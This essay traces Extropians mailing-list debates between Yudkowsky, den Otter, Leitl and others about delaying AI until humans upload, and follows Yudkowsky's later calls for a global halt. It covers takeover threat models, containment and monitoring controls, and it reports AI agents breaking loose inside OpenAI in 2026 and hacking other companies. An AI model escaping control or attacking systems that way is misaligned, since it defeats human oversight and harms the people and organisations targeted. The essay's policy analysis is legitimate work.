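In March 1999 Yudkowsky argued that the world was too close to disaster for people to be choosy about who or what became the first Power. Den Otter replied that they had to be choosy, and that a rational person would "delay the Singularity at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself".

Michael Lorrey pointed out that if everyone blocked anyone who might upload before them, nobody would ever upload. Den Otter answered by proposing a group whose members would upload together. But his rule still required him to hold back every AI and every upload outside the group, and outsiders who followed the same rule would try to hold back his group.

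That July den Otter wrote, with a winking emoticon, that it "wouldn't be all that hard" to stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI. Yudkowsky agreed that one bullet would do it, but thought this would delay AI by only a few years. Den Otter replied that a few years might be enough for uploading to come first.

Yudkowsky compared this to trying to "steer a car by selectively shooting out the tires". He argued that which outcome came mattered far more to both of them than whether it came in ten years or twenty. Slowing AI might improve the odds of uploading relative to AI, he said, but it would increase the chance of planetary destruction by much more. He also pointed out that shooting him for wanting a Singularity would end his work on intelligence amplification and the motives of AIs.

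Yudkowsky's point about his own several roles is true of him but has little bearing on delay in general, since a law against building AI need not restrict brain surgery. His point about other dangers is stronger, though how strong depends on the size of those dangers. By his dates, the first upload would come 20 years after AI. On a rough calculation, if other technologies had a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year, a 20-year wait would carry an 18% risk. Yudkowsky at the time gave AI even odds of being benevolent, so the wait would be worthwhile only if uploads had a better than 61% chance of turning out well. If the annual risk were 2%, they would need a 75% chance. He expected nanotechnology to be far more dangerous than that.

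Killing or converting leading researchers would also work less well as computers improved. Yudkowsky wrote that by the time den Otter could secretly run 6,000 people on one machine, Douglas Lenat could get a superintelligence just by rerunning Eurisko, and even "*Spreadsheet* programs would Transcend". He was exaggerating, but if better hardware makes AI easier, each year less talented people could build it, and a ban would have to stop them too.

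### Leitl's window of vulnerability

Leitl told Damien Broderick in May 2001 that people would be "ready" for AI only when they were less vulnerable. By the following year he had turned this into a policy. He wrote to the subscriber Lee Corbin on 8 June 2002 that humans were "slowtime flesh people" who depended on a fragile natural ecology to survive, and that a rapidly self-improving machine could kill them. During this "window of high vulnerability", he wanted people to cut back on experiments in self-improvement, starting with the most dangerous, and to develop technologies that would make humans harder to kill. He admitted that this might not succeed.

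Leitl would have let much AI research continue. He thought that AI at the level of an insect or a small mammal was "rather safe", and he wanted insect-level AI for automated manufacturing because he expected no space exploration without it. But he wanted to discourage groups heading for "criticality", which he defined as human-level AI that could do anything.

Leitl thought people could influence the early stages of a Singularity even if they could not prevent one. On 9 June he sketched a model in which self-improving processes start at scattered points and grow exponentially while the rest of the world changes slowly. In this model, people could reduce the number of starting points and weaken the feedback that drives each process.

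Weaker feedback gives everyone else more time to respond. A process that doubles every day grows a thousandfold in ten days, while one that doubles every month takes ten months. Fewer starting points also help, but only for a while. Suppose each AI project has a 2% chance per year of running out of control. With fifty projects, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 64%. With five projects it is 10%, but the chance over 20 years is still 87%. Leitl's restrictions could therefore work only if they brought the number of dangerous projects close to zero or if uploading arrived quickly. Yudkowsky complained that Leitl had not connected the quantities in his model to anything in the real world.

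Yudkowsky also asked how long the window would last and what would close it. Leitl did not say how long. He blamed the vulnerability mainly on the slowness of biology, and proposed to remedy it by "substrate migration", which meant moving human minds from brains to faster hardware. He said this would also free people from dependence on the natural environment. He expected no definite end to the restrictions. People would go on blocking particular routes to AI "until we feel we're safe", and would eventually be able to deal with a runaway AI "in person, and as meaningful players".

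Leitl himself said the first uploads would be too slow and inefficient to compete with an evolved AI. The restrictions would therefore have to last beyond the first successful upload, until the uploads had matured. Anyone who remained biological would be as vulnerable as before and would depend on the uploads for protection.

### The uploads who wait

On 8 June 2002 Yudkowsky told the list that he had heard Leitl describe a way for many people to begin enhancing their minds together, and he gave more detail the next day. According to Yudkowsky, Leitl had said in an online chat that a small group of uploads, five in the earlier description, would refrain from making themselves more intelligent while they scanned a few million people, suspended the resulting minds and distributed them across the Solar System. They would "remove all the brakes" and let everyone begin to improve only after that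 was done. The plan required all of this to happen before anybody built an AI.

Leitl does not seem to have meant this as a considered plan. By Yudkowsky's account, Leitl had called it only a sample scenario and told him not to take it seriously. Leitl also called it "ad hoc" and too idiotic to put up for general discussion. But when Yudkowsky demanded an alternative, Leitl replied, "I don't have a specific scenario."

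In den Otter's project, each member could start racing the others as soon as he was uploaded, a problem den Otter never solved. The sample deals with this problem because Leitl's passengers could not race while suspended and would wake far apart, which might make it harder for one of them to attack all the rest.

But the passengers would have to trust the five uploads who stayed awake. Spacecraft take years to reach the outer planets, so the five might have to keep their promise for years while somebody continued to suppress AI on Earth. A few million people were less than 0.1 per cent of the world's population. Yudkowsky set aside the ethics and called the scenario "far too hard to be pragmatically feasible".

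Leitl had already worried that early uploads might not wait for everyone else. In May 2001 he compared uploading to a train that some people would choose not to board. Once moving, the train would transform everything in its wake, including the platform where they stood. He hoped that uploads would gradually become indistinguishable from AIs, so that people would no longer face extinction by something unlike themselves. But he called this "iffy", because those ahead might grow impatient with the "dawdlers". In that case, he wrote, "we're dead meat, too".

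A ban on dangerous AI would not prevent an upload from improving its own mind. Leitl feared experiments he called "autoenhancement loops", a phrase that could cover such an upload. But the controls he later listed were aimed at AI projects, and he did not say who would police the uploads.

### Whose research would stop first

Yudkowsky's main objection on 9 June was that a campaign against AI would stop the wrong people. He argued that it would slow non-profit and university research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states. His own institute was a non-profit, so he expected to be among the first to stop.

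This is plausible for a campaign that relies on persuasion. A university depends on public money and its reputation, while a secret military laboratory can ignore public disapproval. A campaign that removed only the most cautious researchers might delay AI slightly but make the eventual AI more dangerous.

Corbin similarly feared that the first group to succeed would be the one that left out the "touchy-feely stuff" that might save his life, so he wanted to encourage AI developers to make their machines friendly, not discourage them from building them. He thought someone would build one anyway. Leitl answered that this assumed AI was certain to arrive during the window and that nobody could intervene. He thought people could close off the easier routes, and that a secret project could not reach the necessary size unnoticed.

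Leitl raised the question of how to enforce a ban but called it "separate" and said people would address it in due time. He expected the public to turn against AI once it took the risks seriously, and hoped that by starting early he and others could influence the rules before people like Francis Fukuyama, a political theorist who wanted tighter control of biotechnology, took over the debate. Yudkowsky replied that enforcement was "the crux of the entire issue". He suggested that if a vote could abolish AI, people might as well vote to ban every threat to human survival.

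Yudkowsky was right that enforcement was essential to Leitl's proposal. Leitl agreed that AI was easier than uploading, so without an effective ban he had no reason to expect uploads to come first. But this does not show that Yudkowsky's own plan was safe, because Friendly AI might still fail even if nobody could stop AI.

Hal Finney questioned whether a ban was needed. On 9 June he wrote that both men assumed AI would make significant progress fairly soon, despite little evidence that the field was on a successful path. He cited the failures of Cyc, a long-running attempt to give a computer common sense, and said that as far as he knew, no mainstream AI researchers had endorsed Yudkowsky's plan. He thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement might cause severe problems long before AI did. If so, people could have pursued uploading for years without restricting anyone. Finney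 was wrong about the order, but his doubts about the AI projects of 2002 were reasonable.

### Leitl's proposed controls

Another subscriber, Rafal Smigrodzki, finally got Leitl to list measures. Smigrodzki liked Leitl's position better but thought Yudkowsky was probably right that nobody could hold back AI long enough. He asked Leitl how many policemen and soldiers a ban would need, and what kind of laws.

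On 13 June Leitl replied that he did not have time for a proper analysis, but suggested several controls:

- make software vendors legally liable for insecure systems, and break up the existing monopolies
- build networks that operators could monitor in real time and split into isolated parts, with separate circuits for shutting them down
- track hardware purchases, published research and competent AI researchers
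- allow dangerous research only under strict containment

Secure networks would leave fewer idle machines for an escaped AI to take over. Leitl wrote that these measures guaranteed nothing but would reduce the risk with tolerable side effects, some of them beneficial.

Smigrodzki objected that most AI researchers wanted to develop AI on local machines, so network controls would affect only its spread, when it would already be too late. He thought an effective ban would require a world government, surveillance of all sufficiently advanced computers and a willingness to destroy dissenting countries by military force. He predicted that governments would not agree to this until an AI had frightened them, and that by then they would no longer be in charge. He also expected desktop computers to match the human brain by 2020, so even "garden-variety religious nuts" might assemble an AI from downloaded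 parts.

Leitl called that last claim "remarkably silly". He thought the necessary hardware would not arrive before 2040, though he admitted the date was meaningless, and he expected the software to take longer. The only method he thought feasible was to breed an AI by artificial evolution, which would require an enormous number of processors. He compared the controls he wanted to those on genetic engineering with dangerous pathogens, which also needs trained experts, large facilities and special supplies. He argued that a big AI project would be impossible to hide, if only because several well-known researchers would disappear from view.

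This was the most successful part of his argument. Companies now train the most capable models in data centres far too large to hide, so governments could find and regulate these sites. But once a company has trained a model, other people can copy it and run it on much less hardware. Tracking large purchases would be less useful against copies that had already spread.

So Leitl did answer Yudkowsky's demand for concrete measures, though he gave the answer to Smigrodzki. His reply about military research was much weaker. Asked whether military laboratories might build a human-level AI, he wrote, "I have no idea", and added only that defence work tended to be conservative. Some of his controls would have confirmed Yudkowsky's fears, because anyone tracking published research will find university scientists before secret military projects.

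He did not answer the argument that delay would give other technologies more time to cause a disaster. Moving people out of a vulnerable environment might eventually protect them from nanotechnology as well as AI, but not while they were waiting to upload. Leitl told Smigrodzki that he was not very concerned either way, because he thought humanity had a good chance of surviving and that otherwise everyone would die quickly, which "doesn't hurt".

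### Yudkowsky's call for a halt

In 2023 Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down the development of more powerful AI, the kind of ban he had once dismissed as wishful thinking. He said that if he could dictate the law, he would exempt systems that worked only on biology and had not learned from internet text. He hoped that efforts to enhance human intelligence would succeed during the halt.

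Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title summarises their prediction for superintelligence built with anything like present methods. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, had made the same prediction a month earlier and said that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert the catastrophe.

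They have not softened this view. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written for the book's first anniversary, recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and began hacking other companies in July. It appeals for "all hands on deck".

Yudkowsky doubts that a halt alone would be enough. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes him as guessing that if ordinary researchers had a hundred years to work on alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want), they would choose "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had worked at several AI laboratories. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that aligning a superintelligence was "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving indicated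 that he strongly disagreed. If Irving is right, researchers could make good use of a much shorter delay, or might solve the problem without one.

### Smarter people as a way to solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they would use the time to make people smarter in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to the book. They argue that alignment is solvable, but that people are not intelligent enough to know when they have solved it. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who regularly convinced themselves that they were close to turning lead into gold. A person one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice such mistakes before testing their ideas on the world. An AI smart enough to do this work would already be dangerous, and researchers could not reliably check its answer.

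They expect enhanced people to be safer because humans come "pre-aligned", sharing roughly the same emotions and social motives. They think this would hold if enhancement were modest and slow, the candidates were visibly altruistic, and they worked in a well-designed institution. They concede that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the book's website, appeals for scientists and investors. Its reading list covers embryo selection, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces, but includes nothing specifically on uploading. However, the institute has said that Yudkowsky and Soares believe people should stop attempting alignment at their present level of intelligence and instead pursue enhancement, for example by uploading, so that smarter people can take over the work.

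How long a halt must last depends on how people are enhanced. Genetically engineered children would take decades to grow up, as Leitl objected in 1999, and in 2023 Yudkowsky doubted there would be time for them. Editing the brains of adults would be faster if it worked. The book's supplement allows for "years or decades" of research by enhanced people, in addition to the time needed to enhance them.

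Enhancement could also make matters worse if AI development were not halted. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a blog post about human intelligence amplification, argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction. It reasons that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so more would probably help. But less intelligent people might take much longer to build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that people with amplified minds would "tend to devote their lives to AI". He and Soares now insist that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development and that the first step is to shut down the AI companies.

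Anyone designing a ban on AI would also face the old worry that brain research would advance AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises this worry about partial emulations, which AI researchers could use to build dangerous systems. Regulators who wanted uploads but no AI would therefore have to decide which parts of an upload project counted as AI research.

### The January 2026 discussion

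On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky joined Max More, Natasha Vita-More and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, all fellow veterans of the Extropians list, for an online discussion. The Human+ AI Project organised the event and ran it without a moderator. In her invitation in *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) described the four as longtime friends and wrote that Yudkowsky "calls for a global halt".

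Sandberg, a longstanding advocate of brain emulation, suggested it as another route to superintelligence. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he said it would be slow, messy and computationally demanding, but that cheaper data centres were making it more feasible. The uploads would begin with human values and quirks.

Yudkowsky was fairly receptive. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of the group, observe the changes and proceed cautiously until they reached superintelligence or could at least solve alignment. He reasoned that many humans start out friendly, and that people can tell whether they have made a human smarter but can't tell as much about "a little baby AI" that merely says the right things.

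This is a larger version of the three-person arrangement Yudkowsky had described in 1999. It also improves on den Otter's plan to test upgrades on copies of himself, because most of the group would keep their original judgement. But the difficulty Yudkowsky saw in den Otter's group remains. If the modified upload became much more intelligent than the other 99, they might be unable to understand or stop it. The plan would work only if they recognised the danger while they could still switch it off, and if none of them secretly began upgrading.

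When Vita-More asked about countries that broke an agreement, Yudkowsky described a treaty under which the United States and China gave up building AI. If North Korea broke it, they would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons, because they would be "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

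More objected that only an authoritarian world regime could prevent AI development, and that such a regime would threaten humanity's future. He also wanted people to weigh the harm of delay, since everyone alive is dying of ageing, which AI might be able to prevent. Sandberg thought that even dull, bureaucratic treaties could have great influence, but he expected AI to become harder to monitor as it became smaller and more efficient, unlike nuclear weapons programmes, which need enormous enrichment plants.

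Vita-More criticised the case for a halt itself. On the project's website she described an argument that Yudkowsky's metaphors leave out the feedback and human oversight that shape real systems, and present a possibility as inevitable. That argument would be a good reason to reject a ban if oversight can correct an AI before it becomes too powerful to control. Yudkowsky's case depends on that being unlikely, so the disagreement is about what would happen, as he said during the discussion.

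### Which arguments Yudkowsky has kept

Yudkowsky no longer claims that trying to slow AI is wishful thinking. He still accepts the reasoning behind that claim, that restraint fails if only the conscientious take part. His treaty is meant to bind armies and rogue states as well as universities, and bombing data centres is his answer to the question he put to Leitl, "How? Concretely, that is." The treaty still depends on rival governments trusting one another. His old objection that better hardware would put AI within reach of more people also applies to it, and is much the same as Sandberg's point about smaller systems.

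He no longer thinks an AI deserves more trust than an enhanced human. In 1999 he was comparing people with a carefully designed AI whose source code he could read. By 2026 he regarded the AI that companies had built as a "black box" and, in Mindplex's account, saw Friendly AI as a failed project. He said that watching people handle such systems had made him more pessimistic even about transparent designs.

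His view of human character has changed less. In 2001 he warned that evolution had made people sincerely mistaken about their own fitness to hold power. The book's website offers more hope that humans can identify which people are "actually kind". But a sincerely mistaken candidate would still be hard to detect, which may be why he and Soares want slow enhancement and strong institutions.

Yudkowsky also still doubts that a person could become superintelligent with their mind intact. The supplement avoids this problem by proposing that researchers be enhanced only enough to design a safe AI. Den Otter wanted to become a Power, whereas Yudkowsky wants somebody slightly smarter than Einstein to build one. He still aims for designed AI, so the halt is meant to be temporary. Even in 2002, he told Leitl that anything that brought "the transhuman cavalry" would count as a win.

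He also still argues that waiting is dangerous. In January 2026 he cited his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Taken literally, the law implies that the minimum would fall by about 13 points during a 20-year halt. In 1999 he gave this kind of danger as a reason to build AI quickly. He now wants to bring biotechnology under control as well, so that people can wait more safely.
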